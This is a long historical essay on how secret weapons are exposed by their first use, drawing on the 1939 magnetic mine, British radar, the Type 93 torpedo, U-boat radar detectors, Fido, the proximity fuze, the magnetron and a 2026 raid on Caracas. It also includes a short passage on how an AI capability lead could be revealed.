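# First use in war and the exposure of secret military technologies

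## Secret weapons and what an opponent can learn from them

A secret capability is a military means whose value depends at least partly on the opponent not knowing that it exists or how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) calls such means clandestine capabilities and contrasts them with a new tank or missile, which still functions after the opponent has heard of it. First use is the first time the holder uses the capability against an opponent, in war or in a covert operation. Exposure is what the opponent then learns about it, from the use itself or in some other way. Germany first laid its magnetic mine off the British coast in 1939, and less than three months later Britain had learned almost everything about it.

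### The magnetic mine of 1939

Most naval mines before 1939 were contact mines, which were moored to the seabed and exploded when a hull struck them. Every British minesweeper in service at the outbreak of war carried gear only for that type. Germany also had a mine that lay on the bottom in shallow water and exploded when the steel of a passing ship changed the magnetic field around it.

Sinkings off the east coast in the first week of the war made the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, suspect mines that could explode without touching a ship. On 16 September an underwater explosion damaged the steamer *City of Paris* without piercing her hull. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of the British official naval history, treats this as the confirmation, since a contact mine tears a hole in the ship that touches it. Simpson's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic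 Sea Mines* describes cracked plating, burst rivets and fractured cast iron on other damaged ships that made it home, all pointing to a large explosion some way off. A prisoner of war also stated that German submarines were laying magnetic mines. But the navy had no physical proof, as all of the more than 200 mines it examined in October and November were contact mines.

In mid-November only one of the three deep-water channels into the Thames was open. By the end of the year German mines of all types had sunk 79 merchant ships, totalling 262,697 tons. According to the official history, magnetic mines caused a share of these losses out of all proportion to the 470 that Germany laid in the first three months.

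On the night of 22 November a German seaplane dropped two mines by parachute into the Thames estuary. They landed on mudflats at Shoeburyness, which the falling tide uncovered. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry and Chief Petty Officer Baldwin, from the naval mining establishment HMS *Vernon*, emptied their pockets of metal and took out the detonators with non-magnetic tools. The German designers had foreseen capture. According to Simpson, the mine had a device that would have exploded it at any jolt once it had lain on solid ground for seven seconds, but luckily for Ouvry and Baldwin, the aircrew had not pulled the copper strip that switched the device on.

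At Portsmouth the physicist Albert Wood and his assistants took the mechanism apart. Ouvry recalled that Wood understood how the mine worked within twelve hours of its arrival (*Albert Beaumont Wood, O.B.E., D.Sc. Memorial Number*, Journal of the Royal Naval Scientific Service, 1965). In the same issue the chemist Charles Goodeve, who worked on the countermeasures, wrote that Wood had measured the field strength that fired the mine, its time constants, and the features meant to defeat sweeping. The mine fired when the vertical part of the magnetic field changed. A ship built in the northern hemisphere has its north magnetic pole pointing down, so it caused that change when it passed overhead.

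Two remedies followed from this rule. One was to set off the mine when no ship was above it. Wood pointed out that a floating cable carrying a current creates no vertical field on the seabed directly beneath it, so a mine there would not go off and destroy the cable. Goodeve and others used this idea to develop the "double-L" sweep, in which two wooden ships side by side towed long cables and sent pulses of current through them. Simpson dates its first success to 10 February 1940 and credits it with clearing 300 mines by the end of June. The other remedy was to cancel the ship's own field by running current through a coil of cable around the hull, which Goodeve named degaussing. Ships too small to power a coil had their magnetism "wiped" with a heavy cable, and the effect lasted up to six months. In five months the navy wiped 1,000 ships and fitted coils to 2,000 more. At one point the work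 used 1,200 miles of cable a week, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a British wartime narrative of the minesweepers.

The British recovered an intact mine almost ten weeks after the *City of Paris* incident and took another eleven weeks to develop a reliable sweep. Germany had entered the war with only about 1,500 magnetic mines. When its naval staff saw that the British could not sweep them, it planned a large increase in production, but the British found the mine at Shoeburyness before the increase could take effect.

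### Four things an opponent can learn

By December 1939 the British knew a good deal about the mine. They had acquired several kinds of information at different times and used them for different purposes.

At first, the British knew only that Germany was using magnetic mines, which they had learned from damaged hulls and a prisoner's statement. Even that knowledge was useful. The Admiralty set up a special staff under a rear-admiral to speed up countermeasures and diverted ships from ports where it suspected mines. On 21 November it put out the coastal lights in the Thames estuary, which had been helping German minelayers fix their positions, and this brought immediate relief. But sweeps improvised from so little knowledge had only occasional successes, the first on 20 October.

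The British also needed to know what made the German magnetic mine fire before they could settle on a sweep design. Their engineers had tested a magnetic sweep in the Solent in July 1939, and it had worked reasonably well against British mines, which responded to the rate of change of the horizontal field. But a magnetic mine can respond to either the strength of a field or its rate of change, vertically or horizontally, and a sweep that fires one variety may not fire another. After ten weeks of sinkings, the British still did not know which variety they faced, and they found out by examining a captured mechanism for twelve hours.

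Dissection also showed how the mine was built: the gimbals that kept the needle level, the valves that closed under water pressure, and the 24-minute clock that let the mine settle before it armed. Anyone manufacturing the mine would have needed all these details, but hardly any were needed to make the sweep and the coil.

The hardest thing to learn about was the weapon's source, meaning the laboratory, industry or other system that produces weapons or methods. The British knew that the mines were German, but a captured mine contained little information about what its designers would make next. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* describes the consequence. After the British had mastered the magnetic mine, unexplained explosions began again, some of them in water that minesweepers had already cleared, and crews noticed that German aircraft were cutting their engines before they dropped their loads.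 The new mine was triggered by the sound of a ship, and the British had to start the process of discovery again.

Wood partly made up for not knowing the source by working out which mines Germany might use from the physical effects that any ship has on the water around it: magnetism, noise and displacement. He gave the Admiralty his list around the outbreak of war. It included the pressure mine, which Germany did lay later in the war. Such reasoning can narrow the range of surprises, but Wood could not use it to predict when Germany would lay a mine or the exact conditions that would make it fire.

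### Countermeasure and imitation

A countermeasure is a device, tactic or repair that reduces a weapon's effect. Imitation is building the same capability after learning of it. The two require different knowledge and can take very different lengths of time, but people who talk of a weapon "getting out" often don't distinguish between them.

To develop a countermeasure, an opponent mainly needs to know how the weapon works. An opponent who knows only that it exists can still respond in cruder ways, such as closing a port or darkening a coast. Imitating the weapon requires knowing or rediscovering how it is built, and having the factories and materials to build it. Keeping pace with later weapons requires matching the other side's ability to develop them.

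Captain Hans Langsdorff of the German warship *Graf Spee* confused these timescales. He told a British prisoner that Germany had invented the magnetic mine eight years earlier, that its cleverest technicians had found no antidote since, and that the British would now have to start where Germany had begun. But the British could wrap a cable round a ship without repeating those eight years of development. Langsdorff was also wrong about the antidote, if Simpson is right that German engineers had a magnetic sweep of towed bar magnets and, by 1938, a design for a ship with a large magnet to explode mines ahead of it.

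Britain also had its own experience with magnetic mines. The Royal Navy had laid them off the Belgian coast in 1918, and Goodeve described the German weapon as a refinement of the 1918 mine. A newer British type was entering production. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, records a small order in July 1939 and some 200 deliveries by April 1940. The Engineer's *November 1945 how Britain went on the offensive with magnetic mines* quotes a naval correspondent writing in 1945, who said that pre-war work on the magnetism of ships had laid the groundwork for degaussing. The speed of the British response therefore reflects British preparation as much as the captured mine. A navy without this research might have needed far longer to make use of the same mechanism.

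Meanwhile, the British worried that an enemy would copy their own mine. Goodeve recalled that under the policy of 1938, the navy would not use its almost unsweepable mine, except in dire necessity, until it had a countermeasure ready, for fear that the enemy would obtain a specimen. Britain depended on its shipping, and a copy of the mine would have hurt it more than the original hurt Germany. Goodeve was writing a quarter of a century later and in tribute to a colleague, but Wood's own memoir, in the same issue, describes a similar case. By November 1940 his department had designs for a pressure mine, but the navy had not laid it because nobody had a satisfactory way to sweep it. Exposing a weapon can therefore hurt its holder in two ways, since the enemy may learn to counter it or may copy it and use it against the holder.

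### Three routes of exposure

The most obvious way for an opponent to learn about a secret weapon is through its use. The opponent can study the damage, question survivors about what they saw, and sometimes recover an intact specimen. The side using the weapon can reduce this evidence, as the anti-recovery device in the mine was meant to do, but it usually cannot control what happens to a weapon after it has left the aircraft.

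Leaks and espionage can expose a capability before anyone has used it, or reveal more about it than its use has shown. The prisoner's statement about submarines was a small leak. Green and Long describe a larger case from the Cold War, in which a spy ring told the Soviet Union how well the United States could track Soviet missile submarines.

Finally, a holder may announce a secret weapon deliberately. Hitler boasted of one, and the British guessed that he meant the mine. A holder who wants to deter an opponent has a reason to announce a weapon, since the opponent cannot fear one it has never heard of. But the opponent may not believe a bare claim, and a convincing demonstration may reveal enough for it to develop a countermeasure. Green and Long suggest that a holder can sometimes show what a weapon does while deceiving the opponent about how it works. For the mine, that would mean revealing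 that it exists but concealing what makes it fire.

The side that uses a secret weapon may not know how much its opponent has learned about it. In 1939 the Germans did not have to wonder for long, because Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, announced the discovery. Time's *World War Black Moons* quotes his speech to the Empire: "Already we know the secret of the magnetic mine". An opponent with more to gain from silence would have let the Germans go on trusting their weapon.

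### How much knowledge takes away

Some weapons are nearly worthless once the opponent understands them. The clearest example is an attack through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied on such flaws. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can send a single repair to every user, and the attack then fails on each machine where the repair is installed. Writing the repair takes far less work than finding the flaw and building a weapon around it.

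A bomb that the opponent cannot stop is at the other end of the range. The opponent may know its principle, its yield and the aircraft that carries it, but the bomb will still destroy a city. People can reduce the harm somewhat by dispersing or digging shelters. Exposing such a bomb mostly threatens the holder's monopoly, because others can imitate it. Imitation usually takes longer than a software repair because it requires an industry.

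The magnetic mine falls between the two. It kept sinking ships that had no coil, and protecting the rest took thousands of refits and much of the country's copper. The Navy Museum's *Degaussing* notes that the captured mechanism had adjustable sensitivity, with a scale marked in units of magnetic field, so even an opponent who fully understood one mine could not be sure how the next would behave. How much a holder loses by exposure depends on whether a countermeasure exists, what resources it takes, how quickly the opponent can apply it, and how easily the holder can vary the weapon.

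Anyone who holds a secret capability has to consider how much its first use will reveal, and how that should affect when to use it. The political scientist Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, saw the same problem in cracked codes, double agents and new weapons. He argued that achieving surprise usually puts the means of surprise at risk, so the holder has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for a more important occasion that may never come.

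An AI lead, meaning having AI systems substantially more capable than any rival's, raises both questions again because it is a source of advantages. Its holder might use it to find software flaws, design weapons or plan operations. A rival could take apart one of these products, as Wood took apart the mine, without discovering that an AI system had made it. The holder then loses that product but can make another. If the quality or number of the products reveals the AI system, the rival has reason to build its own or to steal or attack the holder's, and the holder may have only a short time to use its lead.

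## How an opponent works out what hit it, and how users hid the cause

The side hit by a new weapon has to work out the cause from the damage. It starts with an unexpected effect, such as a ship exploding in water that minesweepers have cleared. Its officers list the possible causes, then look for evidence that only one of them would leave. The Admiralty did this in September 1939, when it took the unpierced hull of the *City of Paris* as evidence against a contact mine.

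This reasoning can fail early, if nobody considers the true cause, or late, if a remedy appears to work and people stop looking. The German air force, the US Navy and the German U-boat command all made such errors between 1939 and 1943. The true causes stayed hidden from them for about seven months to more than a year.

### Why a new weapon passes for an old one

Suppose a navy loses a destroyer to an underwater explosion at night, with no enemy ship in sight. (The numbers that follow are invented.) Asked beforehand what would cause such a loss, its staff would have put 2 per cent on a torpedo of extraordinary range and 98 per cent on the familiar causes, submarines and mines. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is:

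*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The odds beforehand are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the long-range torpedo is responsible, divided by the probability if a familiar cause is responsible. A submarine attack also produces an explosion with no ship in sight. If it does so just as often, the ratio is 1 and the odds after the loss are still 1 to 49. Ten more such losses would not change them. Even a rise in total losses may prove little, because an enemy with more submarines would also cause one.

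Suppose that the escorts searched with sonar and found no submarine, and that the staff judge this three times as likely if the torpedo came from far away. One such loss raises the odds to 3 to 49, or about 6 per cent. Four such losses multiply the original odds by 81, which gives 62 per cent. That figure is too high, because the calculation treats the four searches as independent. If sonar works badly in those waters, that one fault explains all four failures, and the later ones add very little evidence.

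The staff's conclusion also depends on their starting opinion. Officers who think the torpedo almost impossible might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and after the same four losses they would raise it only to 0.8 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability of the new torpedo, starting from 2% | Starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Four losses that familiar causes explain equally well | 2% | 0.01% |
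| Four losses, each three times likelier with the new torpedo | 62% | 0.8% |
| One piece of wreckage, 1,000 times likelier with the new torpedo | 95% | 9% |

The wreckage is stronger evidence than four sinkings because almost nothing except the new torpedo could have produced it. A user who wants a weapon to go unrecognised would therefore aim to make its effects resemble those of known weapons and to keep its debris out of enemy hands. Victims have a harder task, because they must look for evidence that familiar causes cannot explain at a time when those causes seem to explain everything.

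### The airship and the towers

Germany tried to identify British radar before the war, working from unusual buildings rather than from losses in combat. Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. Britain was building a line of coastal radar stations, called Chain Home, which could detect aircraft about 100 miles away. The stations needed lattice towers 350 feet high, which were impossible to hide.

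German intelligence mostly thought the towers were a communications network. General Wolfgang Martini, head of the Luftwaffe's signals service, suspected they were radar, since Germany was developing its own. According to *First Airborne Elint Collection?*, a U.S. Department of Defense article for American intelligence staff, he asked for an airship to investigate because only an airship could stay in one place long enough to record a series of signals. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, agreed.

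The airship *Graf Zeppelin* (LZ 130) flew up the east coast of Britain on 12–14 July 1939 and again on 2–4 August, carrying radio engineers and special receivers. On the first flight the engineers heard only an unidentified crackling. On the second they went as far north as the naval base at Scapa Flow and still heard nothing they recognised as radar. The Department of Defense article gives the same findings, but dates the first flight to May and names an older airship.

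Accounts differ on why the German engineers failed to identify British radar signals. WW2 Today's *'Enemy Sighted'* explains that German radar worked at around 200 megahertz and British radar at around 20, so the engineers were searching the wrong part of the spectrum. Bournemouth University's *The prototype CH system* holds that they did receive the British transmissions but took them for interference, perhaps from the electricity grid. Martini said after the war that his scientists had heard signals but ruled them out because German naval radar used much higher frequencies. Ernst Breuning, who ran the radio work on board, blamed Martini's own powerful test transmissions for drowning out the band the British were using. In most of these versions, the Germans assumed that British radar, if it existed, would resemble theirs, and so they discounted the evidence that it was different.

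According to Pen & Sword, a publisher of military history, Martini still believed that the towers were radar after his search failed, and decided that the stations had been switched off during his flights. That was sensible, but the failure weakened his case with Göring, who took little interest in British radar.

The British had been watching him throughout. Chain Home operators saw an echo so large that they first reported 50 to 100 aircraft, approaching at only 60 miles an hour. British listeners also picked up a message the crew radioed home over the Humber, giving their position as a few miles off the Yorkshire coast. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, this amused Fighter Command, whose plotting table showed the airship in cloud over Hull, well inland.

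The British kept this secret. Pen & Sword reports that they chose not to send aircraft to investigate, in case doing so showed the Germans that they had been spotted. Newspapers, however, reported that a trainer and a patrol aircraft went up from Dyce, near Aberdeen, to look at the airship in August. People on that coast, including a lighthouse keeper, could see the airship, so the arrival of two slow aircraft would hardly have led the Germans to suspect radar.

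After France fell in the summer of 1940, Martini set up ground listening stations across the Channel from England, and these showed that the British were ahead of Germany in radar. By then the war was almost a year old, and the Luftwaffe was about to fight over southern England. Only after the war did Martini learn, to his amazement, that the British stations he had gone to investigate had plotted his airship from Scotland to the Thames.

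### Torpedoes from beyond the horizon of belief

The US Navy had a better start than Martini. In 1940 a Japanese informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of the Type 93, a torpedo that Japanese warships had carried since the 1930s. It burned its fuel in compressed oxygen instead of the usual compressed air, which gave it more range and left almost no trail of bubbles. It could run 22 nautical miles at 35 knots, or 12 at 50 knots. Japanese crews usually fired it from 6 to 11 miles away, while American ships fired their torpedoes from within 5.

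According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), a history published by the US Navy's historical command, naval intelligence considered the source of the warning impeccable and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes. The Bureau dismissed it because its officers thought that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than the United States, and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. Both the American and British navies had experimented with oxygen and all but given it up because of the danger. The Bureau thus treated its own abandoned project as evidence of what the Japanese could do, and began the war believing that the correct explanation was extremely unlikely.

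The Allies first met the Type 93 torpedo at the battle of the Java Sea in February 1942, where two Japanese cruisers, unseen by their targets, sank the Dutch cruisers *De Ruyter* and *Java*. Over the next year and a half, it struck ship after ship whose crew thought they were out of torpedo range. Some blamed the hits on submarines. War History Online's *With the Type 93 Torpedo, the Allies Didn’t Know What Hit Them* lists mines as another suspected cause. Both explanations were plausible. Japanese submarines were operating around the Solomon Islands, where much of this fighting took place, and one torpedoed and sank an American landing ship there in July 1943.

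The loss of the destroyer *Strong* shows how the error sustained itself. On the night of 4–5 July 1943 an American force was shelling Japanese positions around Kula Gulf, in the Solomons. Three Japanese destroyers saw the gun flashes, fired 14 torpedoes and turned for home. One torpedo hit *Strong* from 22,000 yards, or 11 nautical miles, according to WW2DB's *5 Jul 1943*, which says the Americans never detected the destroyers and blamed a submarine. Cox (2018), in *Central Solomon Islands Campaign*, says instead that American radar did pick up the Japanese group, but officers judged it too far away to be a threat. If Cox is right, the officers' mistaken belief about torpedo range led them to dismiss evidence that should have corrected it.

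The following night Type 93s sank the cruiser *Helena* in the same waters. A week later, at the battle of Kolombangara, Rear Admiral Walden Ainsworth planned to close to 10,000 yards (about 5 nautical miles), overwhelm the enemy with radar-directed gunfire, and turn away if the Japanese launched torpedoes. He did not know that his ships would be well within the torpedoes' range at that distance, or that Japanese destroyers could reload at sea. Torpedoes damaged all three of his cruisers and fatally damaged the destroyer *Gwin*.

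Cox writes that American ignorance ended in 1943, after the navy recovered intact specimens following the Guadalcanal campaign. Johnson places one of these finds at Point Cruz, on Guadalcanal, and says that tests on it astonished the Americans. The fighting on the island had ended in February, so if the specimen turned up soon afterwards, the findings had still not reached Ainsworth in July. War History Online gives a later date for full understanding, saying that American analysts identified the torpedo in a wrecked Japanese destroyer in 1943 but did not discover the oxygen system until February 1944. Both dates are more than two years after the informant's warning.

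Cox credits the Type 93 with sinking seven American cruisers, nine American destroyers, the already abandoned carrier *Hornet* and other Allied ships. More than 3,100 American sailors died. Japan had kept the torpedo's secret carefully before the war. Even on the ships that carried it, most of the crew did not know what was in the tank labelled "secondary air". But the Japanese navy did not limit its use of the torpedo once the fighting began. It could fire freely as long as the Americans attributed the hits to submarines.

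### The receiver that took the blame

The U-boat command had already solved a similar problem. Early in 1941, Allied aircraft began hunting submarines with radar on wavelengths of about a metre and a half. They appeared over surfaced U-boats too often for lookouts to be the explanation, and the Germans suspected radar. The Germans captured a set in the spring of 1942 and by that summer had tested the Metox, a simple receiver that picked up the aircraft's radar signals and gave the submarine time to dive. *Metox*, an article on the device, records that U-128 was the first boat to take it to sea, in September 1942, and dived successfully each time it detected an aircraft.

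The best account of what followed comes from OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, which was reading the U-boats' radio messages from late 1942 and could follow the Germans' reasoning. Its *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence* describes traffic in November and December that was full of radar warnings, which showed that the Metox was working.

In February and March 1943 the Allies introduced an airborne radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, but the German Metox receiver covered nothing shorter than 60 centimetres. Aircraft began to attack U-boats without warning, sometimes at night, and captains reported that the attackers had no radar. But on 7 March one captain, Werner Hartenstein of U-156, signalled: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless." German naval ordnance staff had received a similar hint in late February, when the H2S radar from a captured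 British bomber turned out to use a wavelength too short for their receivers. The right explanation was available within weeks, but the Germans worked through several others first.

German technicians first supposed that the Allies had altered their radar pulses so that operators could no longer hear them in their headphones. In March they added a visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", to the Metox. By chance, some Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using inaudible pulses at the time, and the indicator detected them. OP-20-G thought this coincidence convinced the technicians for as long as two months that they had found the answer. The detections did confirm their theory, but only for those aircraft in the Mediterranean, not for the ones sinking U-boats in the Atlantic.

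Crews had also reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, which suggested infra-red detectors. Technicians spent the summer of 1943 on this idea and coated boats with a paint meant to absorb infra-red rays, but the sinkings continued. Others looked for radar that transmitted in very short bursts. Captains in the Bay of Biscay stopped trusting their receivers and relied on lookouts instead, staying under water at night and surfacing by day to charge their batteries.

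The Germans then began to suspect the Metox itself. They had known since they introduced the receiver that it gave off radio waves, but had considered this unimportant. New tests showed that these emissions were very strong. A captured British airman encouraged the idea that Allied aircraft were homing on them, and in mid-August the command banned the Metox. Each captain had to remove an essential part, lock it away and record in the war log that he had done so.

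The tests had proved that an aircraft could in principle detect a Metox, but not that any aircraft was doing so. The Allies had looked into the method and dropped it because operating conditions aboard aircraft made it too difficult. The mistaken theory also hid a second real cause. British codebreakers had regained the ability to read the U-boats' Enigma messages in December 1942, which helped aircraft find their targets. doc.surf's *Metox radar detector* traces the German error partly to confidence in Enigma. An officer who was sure that the cipher was safe needed another explanation for how the Allies knew where to look, and the Metox offered one.

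By September 1943, about seven months after centimetre radar was introduced, the command knew that Allied aircraft were using it, but still feared that emissions from the boats' own receivers were giving them away. Boats were still being lost with a replacement receiver that gave off only about one twenty-fifth as much radiation as the Metox, which should have counted heavily against that theory. On 5 November the command told captains to stop using the replacement too, because nobody had proved that it was free of radiation. The discovery of centimetre radar had not disproved the emissions theory, and German technicians continued to investigate both.

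The boats remained vulnerable for months after the Germans learned about centimetre radar. Their first receiver for it, the Naxos, broke down constantly and gave so little warning that it was nearly useless. A better aerial made it effective in February 1944, a year after the Allies had begun using the radar. OP-20-G blamed the German obsession with radiation for a great loss of valuable time. Its codebreakers knew the Germans mainly through their radio messages and may have missed doubts that nobody transmitted, but the sequence of bans and replacement receivers is clear enough from the orders.

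### Fido and the proximity fuze

In these three cases, the side with the secret benefited mostly from mistakes its opponent made on its own. With two other weapons, the Allies set out to keep the enemy ignorant and accepted limits on their own forces to do so.

Fido was an American homing torpedo that Allied aircraft first used in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it near a U-boat that had just dived, and it steered towards the noise of the propellers. The Allies called it the Mark 24 mine so that a stray reference in a document would suggest something ordinary. Secrecy mattered because a captain who knew a homing torpedo was in the water could evade it. Fido ran at only about 12 knots, so he could surface and outrun it, or he could stop his motors and leave it no noise to follow. Germany could have countered Fido with a single radio message to all boats, whereas Britain had needed eleven weeks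 of engineering and then thousands of refits to counter the magnetic mine.

To keep the Fido torpedo secret, aircraft crews were to attack boats that had already submerged, and to leave it in its rack if another U-boat could observe the attack. A lone boat sunk under water seldom left survivors to describe what had happened. If its command knew that an aircraft had found it, depth charges were the obvious explanation, so the Germans learned nothing about the new torpedo from the loss. By the usual post-war count, Fido sank 37 submarines.

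The restriction was the biggest handicap against the best targets, the mid-ocean meetings where U-boats on long patrols refueled from supply submarines. An aircraft that found several boats on the surface had to begin with guns and depth charges, and by the time the last boat had submerged, the others might be out of reach. Nobody can say with confidence how many boats escaped this way.

The proximity fuze raised the same problem for gunners. An ordinary anti-aircraft shell had a clockwork fuze, which the crew set to go off when they expected the shell to reach its target. The proximity fuze was a small radio transmitter and receiver in the shell's nose that set off the charge when the echo from an aircraft became strong enough. The cruiser *Helena*, later lost at Kula Gulf, had the first success with it in January 1943.

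Cox recounts an action on 17 February that suggests why the fuze was hard for an opponent to recognise. Twelve Japanese torpedo bombers attacked an American convoy off the Solomons after dark. The ships shot down five, and none of the torpedoes hit. Many of the ships had the new fuzes, but they also had new 40-millimetre guns, and their commander had been expecting the raid since the morning. Even someone who knew exactly what weapons were on board would find it difficult to say how much of the result was due to the fuze. A surviving Japanese pilot would have known only that shells had burst close to him, as well-aimed shells with clockwork fuzes also did.

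The Japanese would have learned much more from an unexploded shell, so the Allies at first allowed the fuze only where duds would sink into the sea. They most feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against the bomber formations attacking its cities. They lifted the restriction for the land war in Europe in December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes, when American artillery began using the fuze to burst shells just above troops on the ground. For almost two years after *Helena*'s success, the armies' howitzer crews had fought with older fuzes in Tunisia, Sicily, mainland Italy and Normandy, while ships regularly fired the new one.

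The delay also meant that German soldiers had no chance to collect duds until the war in Europe had less than five months left, which was too little time for Germany to study the fuze, copy it and mass-produce it. The Allies could not have known this in early 1943, and a longer war might have made the restriction look either wiser or more wasteful.

Neither restriction required the Allies to lie about the cause of a loss, because depth charges and accurate gunnery were already plausible explanations. Other secrets, such as Ultra, the intelligence from broken ciphers, did require deception. Allied commanders would send a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they already knew about, so that the convoy's crews would blame the aircraft for the attack that followed.

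### Caracas, 3 January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Venezuela had bought Russian S-300 and Buk-M2 anti-aircraft missiles from 2009 onwards, and its leaders had boasted about them. The missiles did nothing to stop the raid, and much of the city lost electricity. People all over the world knew about these effects within days, which made them far more public than those of Fido or the Type 93, but their cause is still disputed.

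Three weeks later, President Trump told the New York Post that the cause was a secret weapon he called the "Discombobulator", which he said he was not allowed to talk about. Fortune's *‘The Discombobulator. I’m not allowed to talk about it’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Venezuelan missile crews were "all set for us" but that "they pressed buttons and nothing worked".

A senior US official then said that the president had probably described several capabilities as if they were one. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the official described cyber tools that disabled early-warning systems and acoustic devices that disoriented people on the ground. The White House press secretary had circulated a statement by a Venezuelan guard, who described an intense sound wave and a feeling that his head was exploding. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a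 more conventional account, in which more than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases to knock out radar and air defences. Hilotin's *'Discombobulator', a classified device used in the Maduro raid?* lists other suggestions, including radar jamming, a heat ray, and graphite bombs that short-circuit power lines. According to press reports, the operation also used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic.

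The New York Times had already offered a more ordinary explanation on 12 January, before Trump's interview, in a report that Deccan Herald republished in full as *Russia's fearsome arsenal fizzled in Venezuela. Here's why*. American officials told The New York Times that Venezuela had not connected the missile systems to radar. Four current and former officials described years of missing spare parts and too few people who knew how to operate or repair the equipment. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (2026), former officials and outside analysts thought that the systems were not linked to one another and might not have worked for years. Two former officials suggested that Russia had quietly let the systems decay to avoid a crisis if Venezuela shot down an American aircraft.

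The batteries' failure to fire does not help to choose between these accounts. A missile crew fails to fire if a secret weapon has burned out its electronics, hackers have blinded its radar, a bomb has hit the launcher, or nobody ever plugged the system in. The failure is about equally likely under each account, so in the terms of the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Some of the other evidence does distinguish between these explanations. In photographs, videos and satellite images, the Times found burned-out Buk launchers and a command vehicle among the ruins of warehouses in La Guaira and Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas. Nobody was trying to fire the launchers in storage, so at those sites at least, Venezuela was not "all set". CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro’s Capture* notes that in October 2025, before the raid, a Venezuelan minister went to Moscow, reportedly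 with a letter asking for more radars, more air defences and help with repairing fighter aircraft. That request fits neglect better than it fits defences that were in good order until a new weapon disabled them.

But neglect does not explain the guard's story, if that is accurate, or rule out cyber attacks or jamming against the equipment that still worked. The images show only some of the launchers, including wrecks at two airfields where the crews may have been on duty. Most of the testimony about unconnected radars came from American officials speaking anonymously, who might have preferred press stories about Venezuelan incompetence to stories about their own methods. Trump had an obvious reason to advertise a wonder weapon. Poor maintenance probably explains much of what happened and several known tools explain the rest, but no public evidence rules out a new device.

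Venezuelan technicians could settle more of this than any outsider. They know which systems were switched on that night, and they can examine the surviving electronics for damage that no bomb or software fault would cause. Russian and Chinese specialists would want to see the same equipment, since their own forces rely on similar systems. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has been pressing the interim government in Caracas to expel Russian, Chinese, Cuban and Iranian advisers. He has wider political reasons, but if he succeeds, the Russian and Chinese specialists will lose access to the equipment.

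## What captured equipment gives away: radar and stealth aircraft

The burned-out launchers near Caracas can at best show what an American weapon did to them. An opponent who captures the weapon itself can take it apart, as Wood did with the magnetic mine. To benefit, the opponent needs a weapon that survives in a state worth studying, engineers who can work out how it works, and a factory that can produce a countermeasure or a copy in useful numbers. After a British bombing radar came down near Rotterdam in February 1943, German engineers understood the essentials within weeks. Germany then took about seven months to field a receiver that could detect it, and two years to field a radar of the same kind.

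### The argument over the magnetron

In 1942 British bombers navigated at night using radio signals from stations in Britain. The signals reached about 220 miles, which covered the Ruhr but not Berlin. H2S, a radar carried on the bomber itself, swept a beam across the ground and displayed the echoes on a screen as a rough map, with towns bright and water dark.

A sharp map needs a narrow beam, and an aerial small enough for an aircraft produces a narrow beam only at short wavelengths. The cavity magnetron, a valve that generates powerful radio waves about 10 centimetres long, made this possible. On 21 February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at Birmingham University, obtained 400 watts from one. *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) gives this as about a hundred times the power previously available at that wavelength. The laboratory device needed a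 permanent vacuum pump, so the General Electric Company at Wembley turned it into a sealed valve that an aircraft could carry.

Many people in the Air Ministry did not want the magnetron to fly over Germany. They feared that the Germans would build receivers to detect its signals and copy it for their own night fighters. Its body was a solid block of copper that no demolition charge of reasonable size was likely to destroy. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted H2S, the bombers' ground-mapping radar, to use a klystron instead, a valve made mostly of glass and thin metal that would break in a crash. In tests, the klystron gave between a twentieth and a thirtieth of the power, and the radar could find a town from only 10 miles away instead of 35. The H2S engineers replied that Germany would need two years to build a radar around a captured magnetron, and might already be working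 on one. On 15 September 1942 Churchill released the magnetron to the bombers.

Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted submarines, wanted a radar made from the same components. An aircraft lost at sea was very unlikely to give the Germans a magnetron, and that September the planners gave the maritime version priority. But the bombers flew with the magnetron first, so a single crash on land could expose the maritime radar too. A crash soon did expose it, although the U-boat command kept blaming the Metox.

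Bernard Lovell, who led the H2S team, later thought that Britain had been too cautious. In *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, he estimated that belief in the magnetron's secrecy delayed its use by six months and led to the loss of nearly a million tons of merchant shipping. His estimate assumes that Coastal Command could have had the equipment six months sooner, which is doubtful given the rate of production. Churchill had demanded 200 H2S sets by mid-October 1942, but only 24 bombers had one by 1 January 1943. Engineers did spend time on the klystron because of the secrecy argument, so that argument may account for part of the delay.

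### The Rotterdam set

The RAF first used its H2S radar on 30 January 1943, against Hamburg. On the night of 2–3 February, during a raid on Cologne, a German night fighter shot down an H2S-equipped Stirling bomber near Rotterdam. The display unit was beyond repair, but the Germans salvaged nearly everything else. Captured airmen helped make up for the loss of the display by confirming that the radar scanned the ground to find targets.

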